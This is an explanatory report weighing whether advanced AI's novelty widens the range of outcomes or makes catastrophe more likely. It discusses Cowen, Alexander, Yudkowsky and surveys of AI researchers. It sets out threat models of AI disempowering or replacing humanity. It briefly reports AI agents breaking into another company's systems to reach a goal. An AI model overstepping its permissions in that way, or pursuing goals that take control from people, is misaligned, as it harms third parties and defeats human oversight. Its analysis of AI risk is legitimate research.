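# Whether the novelty of AI should widen uncertainty about its outcomes or raise the probability of catastrophe

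## What is disputed and the ideas needed to follow it

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers disagree about whether such systems could end human life or take control of the future from humans. Part of the disagreement is about how to assign a probability to something that has never happened. One guide is the history of technology, in which people have invented many powerful things and humanity has survived. Those who set this record aside usually hold that advanced AI differs from all past technologies in ways that make their record a poor guide (the novelty claim). If the novelty claim is right, it might imply only that the range of possible outcomes, good and bad, is wider, or it might imply that catastrophe is more likely.

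Palladium's magazine essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues from the record of forecasts that civilization would end. It lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier examples and AI as the latest. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues more bluntly that because the base rate of human extinction (its frequency in comparable past cases) is zero, any estimate of the threat from technology "ought to start from zero". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gave the usual reply to the BBC in September 2026: "We've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us" (reported in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

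In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander gives two conflicting base rates for catastrophe. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none killed humanity, which suggests a rate near 0%. There have also been about a dozen cases of a sapient species giving rise to a more intelligent successor, and on his count the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a rate near 100%. The second count is loose, since an ancestor that slowly turns into its descendant has not been wiped out by it. Alexander's aim is to show that a base rate is worth little without an argument for choosing those comparison cases over others, and he is not really defending the second count.

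The record of past inventions is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If every major invention carried a 1-in-200 chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have about a 61% chance of surviving a hundred of them (0.995^100). Surviving that many does count against a risk of 5% per invention, which would make survival less than 1% likely, though only survivors can observe such a record. The record also reflects what people knew how to do. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, simple procedure by which a small group could do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen points out that a few decades before Hiroshima, hardly anyone suspected that bringing two inert lumps of metal together could destroy a city.

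### What counts as a catastrophe

In this report, "catastrophe" means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Current warnings often concern only one of these. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems conform to human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". People could survive such a loss of control.

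The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) why extinction alone is a poor definition of existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the worry has to be about premature extinction. Some futures with survivors also seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilization never returns, or a world dictatorship that never ends. The philosopher Toby Ord includes such futures by defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a phrase quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Ord's *The precipice* counts unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes alongside extinction.

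The definition used here, in terms of extinction and control, differs slightly from Ord's and Greaves's. Both would count a permanent human dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, but this definition does not, because some humans would still be in charge. It does count the replacement of humanity by AI as a catastrophe, even in the case Greaves allows might not be a disaster, where the successors are intelligent, sentient and live well. The advantage of this descriptive definition is that people can estimate the probability of catastrophe without first agreeing on what makes a future valuable.

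Other definitions of catastrophe have a much lower threshold. An MIT study of June 2026, described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. COVID-19 far exceeded the first two thresholds. The study's panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach that level by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, asked instead about the death of at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds that events that killed 1% of humanity within a decade have occurred at a rate of about 2% a year since 1500, while the rate for events that killed 10%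 is 0.2%. The probability of a catastrophe under one definition is therefore a poor guide to its probability under another.

Sorting outcomes into "good" and "bad" loses the same information. A recession and extinction are both bad, but the dispute over novelty is about the far ends of the range. At the good end, Greaves discusses the "existential eucatastrophe", an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. Survey researchers have used a five-step scale, which in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) runs from "extremely good (e.g., rapid growth in human flourishing)" through on balance good, more or less neutral and on balance bad to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Respondents divide 100% among the five steps, assuming that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Even this scale is crude for the dispute over novelty, because it is unclear where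 a respondent should put a future in which people live comfortably under AI systems that they can never again overrule.

### Distributions, priors and optimizers

A probability distribution divides 100% among a list of possible outcomes, as in an answer of 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5% on the five-step scale. Its tails are the far ends, here the 5% for extremely good and the 5% for extremely bad. Its spread is how far the probability lies from the average. *Forecasting AI Progress* numbers the steps from 2 down to −2, so the spread can be measured by the variance, which is the sum of each step's squared distance from the average multiplied by that step's probability. The variance is 0.8 for this answer and 2.0 for an answer of 20% on every step. Both answers average to neutral, but the second has much heavier tails, with 20% at each end instead of 5%.

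AI researchers tend to give some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 64% did so. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of that group still put at least 5% on extremely bad outcomes, so roughly a third of all respondents held both views. The median answer for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, and the mean was 9% because a minority gave high figures. That gap reflects disagreement between people, not how widely any one person spreads their own probabilities. The next survey in the series, from December 2024, asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, which is close to catastrophe as defined above. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for that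 survey, along with the survey team's warning that even experts may be inaccurate about a risk with no precedent.

A prior is the probability someone holds before taking a piece of evidence into account. Suppose one compound in a thousand cures some disease, and a laboratory test is positive for 90% of the compounds that work and 10% of those that don't. A compound that tests positive then has only about a 0.9% chance of being a cure. If half of all compounds worked, that chance would be 90%. When there is little evidence, as with AI systems that nobody has built yet, the answer may depend mostly on the prior. An ignorance prior is the one to hold when nothing yet favours any possibility over another. There are rival rules for choosing it. One of them, maximum entropy, picks the most spread-out probability distribution that fits the known facts.

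This also exposes a problem with the advice to start from zero. Under the standard rule for learning, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the new probability of X after evidence E is the probability of X and E together, divided by the probability of E. If X starts at exactly zero, the probability of X and E together is also zero, so no evidence can ever raise the probability of X. The sensible reading of the advice is "start very low", which requires someone to decide how low.

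An optimizer is a system that selects actions by how well they achieve a goal. A simple example is a route planner that compares routes and picks the fastest. It will send lorries past a primary school to save a minute, because its only goal is the shortest driving time. The L.A. Times describes AI systems causing harm in a similar way, by taking illegal or dangerous steps towards goals that people set. It cites the 700 AI agents at OpenAI that broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem.

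### Three things "wider uncertainty" can mean

People who say that novelty should make everyone more uncertain may mean any of three things. An example from the economics literature, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps to distinguish them. An urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion.

In the simplest sense, wider uncertainty means that probability is more spread out over the possible outcomes. It is more spread out for a draw from an urn with thirty red, thirty blue and thirty yellow marbles than for a draw from one with eighty red, five blue and five yellow. Anyone who knows what is in either urn knows the probabilities exactly. For AI, more spread means moving probability from the middle of the range of outcomes towards the ends.

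Being less confident about the probability itself is a separate kind of uncertainty. Suppose a person considers every number of blue marbles from 0 to 60 equally likely. Her probability of drawing blue is 1/3, the same as for red, but she is less sure of the figure for blue. If she draws five marbles, putting each one back, and all five are blue, her probability that the next is blue rises to about 58%. No series of draws would change her view of how many marbles are red, because she already knows the number. Hinton's remarks on AI seem to express this kind of uncertainty. He said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" about the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, while also calling 10% a not unreasonable estimate.

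Someone can also decline to give a single number and say only that the probability of blue lies anywhere from 0 to 2/3, without averaging over the possibilities. Philosophers call this imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy represents the person's belief as a committee in which every member has a precise opinion. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, thought that declining to give a number could rest on "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one. AI is arguably a better case for this than the urn. The urn contains a definite number of blue marbles, so there is a correct figure to be unsure about, but it is hard to say what the corresponding fact would be for human extinction by AI.

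One can accept any one of these and reject the others. The outcomes of a fair die are more spread out than those of a loaded one, but its chances are known exactly, so a wider spread doesn't require less confidence. Someone torn evenly between a 1% and a 19% chance of catastrophe should say 10% if she has to give one figure, as would someone completely sure of 10%. She is less confident, but her probabilities over outcomes are no more spread out. Refusing to give a number doesn't require a wide spread either. Suppose one member of a two-person committee puts 95% on good outcomes and the other puts 95% on bad ones. Neither distribution is especially spread out, but anyone who takes both members seriously has no single probability to report.

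### The three positions

According to the symmetry argument, a technology unlike all earlier ones could turn out far better or far worse than they did, so novelty alone is no reason to expect catastrophe. Anyone who expects catastrophe therefore needs a further argument about AI in particular. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) expresses a similar view in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, where he predicts great upheavals "both good and bad".

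Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others disagree. They argue that people would not survive in most of the futures a powerful optimizer could bring about, because human survival depends on many conditions that few goals would require. In their view, not knowing what an advanced AI will aim at is itself a reason to expect catastrophe.

Defenders of imprecise probability hold that the evidence does not support any single probability of catastrophe, so the estimate should be a range. They therefore object to both a confident 1% and a confident 90%, and they do not accept 50% as neutral.

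The camps disagree partly about the mathematical question of whether adding spread to a distribution also raises the probability of catastrophe, and by how much. An ignorance prior also depends on what it ranges over, and Yudkowsky's side starts from the goals an AI might have, while the symmetry argument starts from how things might turn out for people. Two further disagreements are about AI itself. The first is whether training on human data and human feedback reliably shapes a system's goals. If it does, treating those goals as a draw from all possible goals ignores evidence. If it shapes them only roughly, a great deal depends on the second question, whether strong optimization turns a slightly wrong goal into a disaster or only a slightly worse result. How people represent their uncertainty also affects what they should do. Someone with one probability for each outcome can weigh the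 possible gains from AI against the possible losses and act on the balance, but someone with a range of probabilities may find that building the technology looks right at one end of the range and reckless at the other.

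## The case that novelty widens the range in both directions

In its strongest form, the symmetry argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI differs from all past technologies in ways that make their record a poor guide.
2. That record is a main reason for expecting AI to turn out roughly as other big inventions did, with a lot of disruption, some serious harm and a net benefit.
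3. Anyone who gives up the record should therefore move some probability from this familiar kind of outcome to outcomes that no past technology produced.
4. Some of those outcomes are extremely good, such as an end to most disease, and some are extremely bad, such as human extinction.
5. Being unlike past technologies doesn't in itself favour either extreme. If the record is a poor guide to how much harm AI could do, it is an equally poor guide to how much good it could do.
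6. So novelty makes both extremes more likely, and someone who expects catastrophe needs a further reason, drawn from how AI works or how people will use it.

On this argument, someone who put the chance of catastrophe near zero because of the historical record has to raise it, by an amount that depends on how much probability she moves to the extremes. Novelty gives no reason to think one extreme more likely than the other, but it doesn't follow that they are equally likely. The argument works best against someone who goes straight from "nothing like this has ever happened" to "it will probably kill us".

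Widening the range in both directions can also make the outlook worse overall. On most accounts past inventions did more good than harm, so accepting premise 3 means setting aside evidence that favored a good outcome. If half of the probability moved from "fairly good" goes to extinction, the higher chance of a very good outcome may not make up for it.

### Cowen's case for agnosticism

Tyler Cowen wrote *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* in March 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4. He thinks nearly all living Americans have spent their lives without truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to bring it. He gives three separate arguments for doubting predictions of doom.

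Cowen argues that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would lead to. He counts among their results the scientific and industrial revolutions, as well as the Wars of Religion and the spread of writings by Lenin, Hitler and Mao. People at the start of the fossil fuel era couldn't foresee its results either. He allows that people can predict the short-term effects of such technologies, imperfectly, but says that no one can predict the medium or long term. He applies this to both Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

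The printing press is a good example for premise 4, since a single invention contributed to both enormous benefits and enormous harms. Cowen says that anyone rerunning history would take the press again, but this supports going ahead with AI only if AI resembles the press, which the novelty claim denies. His argument from the record of bad forecasting, however, gets stronger as AI gets more novel, because if people could not foresee the effects of a machine for copying text, they are unlikely to do better with something stranger.

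He also argues that every specific scenario is unlikely, and recommends "radical agnosticism" instead of arguing with the pessimists on their own terms. He is especially scornful of nine-part arguments built on newly invented concepts. If each of nine steps has a 90% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has about a 39% chance of being right. At 80% a step, it has about a 13% chance. The same calculation applies to a nine-step story about how AI ends poverty.

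In the third argument, Cowen says that people who tell stories about the future from a blank slate become more pessimistic the longer they talk, because it is easier to destroy than to create. Someone predicting destruction can just say "boom!", but someone describing a future that works has to explain how a great many things fit together.

Cowen concludes that society should "take the plunge", partly because he thinks the stable world of recent decades is ending anyway. He still supports research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. But he isn't consistently agnostic. Early in the essay he predicts that the good from radical technological change will considerably outweigh the bad, though he has no obvious way to know that if, as he thinks, the long-term effects are unforeseeable.

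### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* is named for the inference from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". He says people used to reason the same way about when powerful AI would arrive. They had no idea when, so they assumed it would not be soon, and then AI advanced faster than most of them expected. Researchers have also moved their forecasts earlier. According to Portfolio, researchers surveyed in 2022 saw a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. That date was 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024.

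Alexander says he has trouble finding the strong version of Cowen's argument, so he reconstructs it in three ways. In the first, the base rate of things killing humanity is very low, so the estimate for AI should stay very low until someone makes a strong argument for raising it, which nobody can do under this much uncertainty. Alexander responds by imagining that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nothing like it has happened before and nobody knows what will follow, but it would be absurd to conclude that the ship is certainly harmless. Alien starships have no base rate, and he thinks the same is true of AI that surpasses humans.

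This is a good reply to anyone who wants to call AI radically uncertain and still rely on the record of past inventions. It doesn't affect the symmetry argument, whose first premise rules out relying on that record. The starship may even support the symmetry argument, because it is frightening for a reason other than its novelty. Its builders can cross interstellar space, so they are far more powerful than anyone on Earth. If the astronomers had instead found a kind of star that no theory predicted, that would also be unprecedented, but hardly anyone would worry about extinction. The fear seems to come from the aliens' power together with our ignorance of what they want. This is the kind of further reason that the symmetry argument requires, and people who worry about AI say that it applies to AI too.

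In the second reconstruction, dying is one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is 1%. Alexander shows how easy it is to list other outcomes for the starship. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or long dead. They might want to buy uranium for their reactor, or like temperatures of 800°F and be on their way to Venus. Inventing another hundred harmless stories would halve the risk to 0.5%, though nothing about the ship would have changed. The argument treats every story as equally specific and equally likely, so the result depends on how someone draws up the list.

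Even without equal probabilities, Cowen's premise that every specific scenario is unlikely doesn't imply that catastrophe is unlikely, because many different scenarios can end in catastrophe. The aliens could kill everyone by conquest, by carrying a disease or by mishandling their engine. Fifty mutually exclusive scenarios like these, each with a probability of only 0.5%, add up to a 25% chance of catastrophe. Fifty unlikely scenarios in which AI goes wonderfully could likewise add up to a large probability.

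A related objection to Cowen is that people can sometimes make a broad prediction even when they can't predict the details. Nobody watching the first humans tame fire could have predicted steel or steam engines, but a clever observer might have guessed that humans would spread and that other animals would suffer for it. Some of Cowen's critics similarly guess that an AI more intelligent than people, much faster, and able to copy itself will probably end up in control by some route, so showing that each particular route is unlikely doesn't answer them. Cowen would presumably reply that a broad prediction about an unprecedented technology also deserves little trust. The critics' prediction rests on a general view about what intelligence does for those who have it. AI's novelty doesn't support that view, and if anything it weakens the comparison with early humans.

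Alexander's third reconstruction is that if nobody can prove a scenario, its probability is zero. He compares this to how doctors reasoned in the early weeks of the coronavirus. He says they looked for studies of whether the virus could spread between people, found none, and told the public that there was "no evidence" of such spread, although there was no evidence against it either. When neither side has proof, he says, people have to make a best guess, usually from base rates. An untested drug probably doesn't cure cancer, because most things don't, but there are no past cases of alien starships from which to estimate a base rate.

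He then makes the stronger claim that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. Anyone who gives a different number is relying on something other than uncertainty and has to present a specific case. This is a fair challenge to Cowen, who calls the danger a "distant possibility" and never gives a number. But the rule has a problem as a way to get probabilities from ignorance. Applying it to "AI will cause extinction", "AI will bring a golden age" and "AI will change little" gives three incompatible outcomes a total probability of 150%. People also know more about AI and extinction than they do about bloxors.

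Alexander doesn't follow the rule for AI. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33% and attributes this estimate to having thought about the question a lot, but he doesn't explain in the essay how he arrived at it. His criticism of Cowen doesn't need that explanation, because he only has to show that uncertainty is no reason to feel safe. But his essay gives no more support for 33% than Cowen's gives for "distant".

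### What is left of Cowen's argument

Cowen gives reasons to distrust long arguments for doom. If those reasons are good, the arguments have not shown that catastrophe is likely, but it doesn't follow that catastrophe is unlikely. Nobody has shown that an untested drug works, but nobody has shown that it doesn't work either, as they have for a drug that failed a large trial. If every argument for AI catastrophe failed, AI would be like the untested drug, and the probability of catastrophe would return to whatever it was before anyone made the arguments, which people disagree about.

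The distinction counts against pessimists too, because failing to show that AI is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous. If nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, then anyone who is 99% sure that catastrophe will or won't happen claims to know too much. Cowen's agnosticism is probably best used as a reason for confident people on both sides to become less confident, and it doesn't support the conclusion that AI will turn out fine.

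His point about storytelling holds up better than his other points, and none of Alexander's three reconstructions includes it. Someone in 1750 who learned that machines would one day do nearly all the farm work could easily picture millions of hungry labourers. She would almost certainly not picture software companies, physiotherapists or paid holidays, because she would first have to imagine the dozens of other changes that each depends on. The bad future takes far fewer steps to describe than the good one, regardless of which is more likely.

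Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who have argued about AI risk for years would end up pessimistic 80% of the time if the danger were real and 70% of the time if it weren't. Learning that one of them is pessimistic should then raise someone's estimate of the danger from 10% to only about 11%. If the second figure were 20%, the estimate should rise to about 31%. A strong storytelling bias therefore makes the pessimism of long-time worriers very weak evidence of danger, but it doesn't make it evidence of safety, because the estimate still doesn't fall below 10%. The bias also doesn't show whether their arguments are sound, which someone can check without considering who believes them.

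A more awkward problem for Cowen is that his explanation of the bias could undermine premise 5. He says that it is easier to destroy than to create, and he seems to mean this about the world as well as about stories. If good futures are hard to describe because they need many things to go right at once, they may also be hard to reach, and a technology that disrupts everything would be more likely to lead to a bad one. Cowen can answer that billions of people, firms and governments constantly fix what breaks, and that storytellers leave out most of this work. His appeal to his readers' "inner Hayekian" suggests something similar, since the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that societies achieve a great deal of order that nobody planned. This answer works well for the printing press, but it is less clear that it covers a technology that might outcompete the people doing the fixing.

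### How AI researchers spread their probabilities

The best-known evidence on whether experts expect extremes in both directions comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. Portfolio reports that the team invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

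Their median estimate for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 edition. Across three slightly different versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, according to quartiles quoted in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider can't defer to it as she could to a real consensus.

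These questions are only about the bad end. A respondent who gives 10% to disempowerment might give 60% to a golden age or nothing at all. The five-step question, from extremely good to extremely bad, is more useful here because it covers both ends. In the 2016 edition, which had 352 respondents, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives these median answers:

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median probability, 2016 |
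|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 5% |

The medians add up to only 80% because each one comes from a separate ranking of the answers, so they don't describe any single person's view. They do suggest that the typical researcher gave some weight to both extremes but leaned towards the good one, where the median was four times as high. This lean matters to anyone who cites the survey in favour of the symmetry argument, because most respondents judged good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

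Later editions kept almost all the questions the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the results can be compared over time to some extent. In the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents, nearly half of the net optimists (those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad) still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, as noted earlier. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that a slightly larger share of net pessimists, 59%, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. AI Impacts concluded from the survey that there were few confident optimists or pessimists.

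That is probably right, but 5% is a low threshold. A respondent who puts 90% on extremely bad outcomes and 5% on extremely good ones meets it, and few people would call her uncertain. The figures show that many researchers don't rule out the extreme they consider less likely, but not that they spread their probability evenly.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the respondents for being so uncertain but said that expecting a middling or neutral outcome made little sense. He thought the probability should be concentrated on very good and very bad outcomes. This goes further than premise 3, which moves only some of the probability away from the middle. It also seems to need a reason beyond novelty, perhaps that machines better than people at everything could hardly leave the world much as it was.

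Smaller polls from 2026 have found a similar division. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports, in Romanian, on a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October. About 49% expected the long-run effect on humanity to be good or very good, 19% expected it to be somewhat bad, and 10% extremely bad. Because each person picked a single answer, these figures can't show how any one respondent spreads probability across the outcomes. But nearly 64% also found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Since 49% and 64% add up to more than 100%, at least 12% of respondents must have both expected a good long-run effect and found that risk plausible.

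The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control by 2050, an outcome close to this report's definition of catastrophe. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said too little is known to make any estimate.

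### Limits of the surveys

The low response rate of the AI Impacts surveys makes it hard to know whom their respondents represent. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, pointed out that only 15% of those invited had answered the 2023 edition, and suspected that researchers with no worries about AI hadn't bothered to open it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also raised the possibility of an alarmist bias. The effect could be large. In the newest edition, about half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment. If only a fifth of nonrespondents would have said the same, the true share would be about 23%. The real figure for nonrespondents is unknown and could also be higher.

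The newest edition probably has too few people from the leading AI companies as well, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. Interviews with their current and former staff don't fill the gap. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research. In it, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says that safety staff are over-represented.

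The wording of some questions greatly changes the answers. The researchers who gave 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply gave 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. The survey team can't fully explain a gap of 56 years between two such similar milestones. Answers about extinction vary less with wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four different wordings produced similar results, and in 2023 the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% across wordings. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, though. AI researchers know how to build AI systems, but forecasting what those systems will do to the world is a different skill, and nobody has a track record of predicting events like these.

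People can also assign a substantial probability to a danger they haven't thought much about. Portfolio notes that in another study, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. The two results are compatible, but they show that we can learn little from a percentage about the thinking behind it.

The biggest limitation for the symmetry argument is that different reasoning can produce identical answers to the five-step question. A researcher who gives 10% to each extreme may have reasoned that AI is unprecedented and could therefore go either way. She may instead have a detailed theory about how AI systems acquire goals, or she may just have picked round numbers that seemed moderate. To find out what novelty contributes, a survey would have to ask the same people about a more ordinary technology, such as a new kind of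 battery, and then ask how much of the difference between their answers comes from AI having no precedent.

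## The case that most novel outcomes of a powerful optimizer are bad

The symmetry argument asks anyone who expects catastrophe for a reason beyond AI's novelty. Eliezer Yudkowsky offers one, and oddly enough it also starts from not knowing what will happen:

1. Nobody knows what an AI far more capable than humans will want.
2. Whatever it wants, it will rearrange the world to get as much of it as possible.
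3. Very few of the arrangements that best serve a goal have living humans in them.
4. So someone who is ignorant about the AI's goals should be confident that humans won't survive.

Adele Lopez's unfinished draft *AGI: The Depth of Our Uncertainty* sums this up in the claim that "our ignorance about AGI implies near-certain doom." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of mental work. Such an AI could cause doom without hating anyone, just as a farmer who drains a marsh to grow barley harms the frogs without having anything against them.

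Yudkowsky starts from the AI's goals, so he can agree that AI is novel and that nobody can foresee what those goals will be, and still deny that this ignorance makes very good and very bad outcomes equally likely.

### Forecasts that sound bold and claim little

Yudkowsky explained this way of reasoning in a blog post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008). A reporter had asked an Australian man about his chances in a new national lottery. "Fifty-fifty," he said, since either he would win or he wouldn't. His mistake was to treat winning and losing as equally likely when only one combination wins. With ten million combinations, someone who knows nothing about the draw should be 99.99999% sure of losing. That forecast assumes only that the man's ticket isn't special, so it needs no further proof, however confident it sounds. Yudkowsky calls this an antiprediction.

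His second example is a claim about aliens, "They won't have a sense of humor." He thinks this sounds very specific only to humans, who have never met a mind without one. In the comments, one reader objected that useful traits tend to turn up repeatedly, and pointed to rhyme, which looks like a human quirk but makes a poem easier to remember. Another said that a list of conceivable attributes doesn't show which minds are possible. These objections apply to AI as well. Lottery organizers make every combination equally likely, but nobody has done that for the goals of AI systems.

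People can also easily slip a real prediction in among the antipredictions. The same post suggests that an AI might go from below human ability to above it in less than a week. In a comment on MinibearRex's repost of the essay (2012), a reader called DanielLC pointed out that ignorance about timescales only supports "less than a week or more than a century". Choosing "less than a week" takes evidence. Yudkowsky's reason for choosing it is that a faster AI would overtake any AI that needed a century, but that is a claim about competition between AI systems, and ignorance alone can't justify it.

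In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI. People tell him that AI could be good or evil, so the chances must be 50-50. He answers that we can be ignorant about a much wider range of outcomes, of which the good ones are a fairly narrow part. He would presumably say the same about Alexander's rule of giving 50% to any statement one knows nothing about. Patel thought this argument might earn Yudkowsky credit as a calm, agnostic forecaster, but that a prediction as extreme as the death of humanity needs a theory with a record of unusually good forecasts.

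Yudkowsky denied that he was claiming so much. "It's all about the ignorance prior," he said, and about knowing the space in which to be "maximum entropy", meaning which possibilities to spread probability over. He said an AI might fill the world with paperclips, staples, tiny spirals, or little devices that output 1s because nothing is easier to predict. He then stopped, because naming particular goals was the opposite of what he was trying to do. He still needs a reason to be ignorant over this space and not another, because critics have often complained that maximum entropy gives results that depend heavily on how someone represents the problem, as Grunwald (2000) notes in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*.

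### From molecules to goals

Yudkowsky's first illustration was that someone who claims to be very unsure about the future should consider most possible molecular configurations of the solar system equally probable. Humans don't exist in most of them, so that person should be almost certain that humans will all be gone. He didn't offer this as his actual forecast.

Taken literally, this argument would also show that humanity will almost certainly be gone by next Tuesday, whether or not anyone builds an AI. It goes wrong because next Tuesday's arrangement of matter depends heavily on today's. Patel later made a similar point, saying that we should expect the world to stay roughly as it is unless someone has very good reasons to think otherwise. Yudkowsky replied that everything people regard as normal has lasted only a tiny fraction of the universe's 13.8 billion years. Patel said a theologian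 could defend the rapture that way. Yudkowsky answered that the rapture violates the laws of physics and his own forecast doesn't. That distinction is fair, but many physically possible things never happen.

When Patel said that equal weight on atomic configurations wasn't a reasonable prior, Yudkowsky agreed and changed the claim. In his amended version, all computations that could be run over configurations of the solar system are equally likely to be maximized. A computation here is something like a rule for scoring arrangements of matter, such as by counting the paperclips or spirals in them. The AI looks for the arrangement with the highest score and brings it about, so humans survive only if that arrangement happens to include them. This version is much better than the original claim because it gives a reason why the future would stop resembling the present.

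Patel replied that people know more than this, since they know the training data and the loss function, which measures the error that training reduces. He granted that neither guarantees anything about the drives that training produces. Yudkowsky said that humans had turned out pretty different from their own loss function, meaning evolution's selection for reproduction. Patel disagreed, and thought that if AI systems stayed as close to their training as humans have to theirs, the result might even be a very good world.

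Patel asked why all sorts of drives should be equally likely when the data is known. Yudkowsky imagined an alien that had watched 10,000 planets go through this and could predict quite narrowly where a given loss function leads. Humans have seen only one case, their own evolution, so they must guess much more blindly. He guesses that an AI will end up in "some random weird place around this loss function".

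The word "around" makes this a different claim from the one about computations. Nearly all possible scoring rules have nothing to do with people. Goals close to predicting human text or winning human approval would mostly have something to do with people, if only in a distorted form. We can't learn how many of these distorted goals would leave anyone alive by counting all possible goals.

Patel asked whether training on human text at least makes a good result more likely than a process untouched by human psychology would. Yudkowsky said perhaps ten times as likely, but he thinks the difference hardly matters, calling it "0% instead of 0%". Suppose, with invented numbers, that one goal in a million would let humans survive, and that training makes each of those goals a thousand times as likely as each of the others. Then he would be right, because humanity's chance of survival would still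 be only about 0.1%. But if one goal in ten would let humans survive, the same training would raise the chance to about 99%. So not knowing what an AI will want settles very little without estimates of how rare the survivable goals are and how strongly training favours them.

Patel also suggested that an AI that wants to predict human output might keep humans around to supply the data. Yudkowsky answered that once the humans are gone, there is nothing left to predict. He added that anyone can invent a contrived motive that only healthy, comfortable humans could satisfy, but that every extra detail makes it less probable. This argument works well against Patel's example, but less clearly against a simpler motive, such as a mild reluctance to kill people, which an AI might pick up from human writing.

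### Goals that are nearly right

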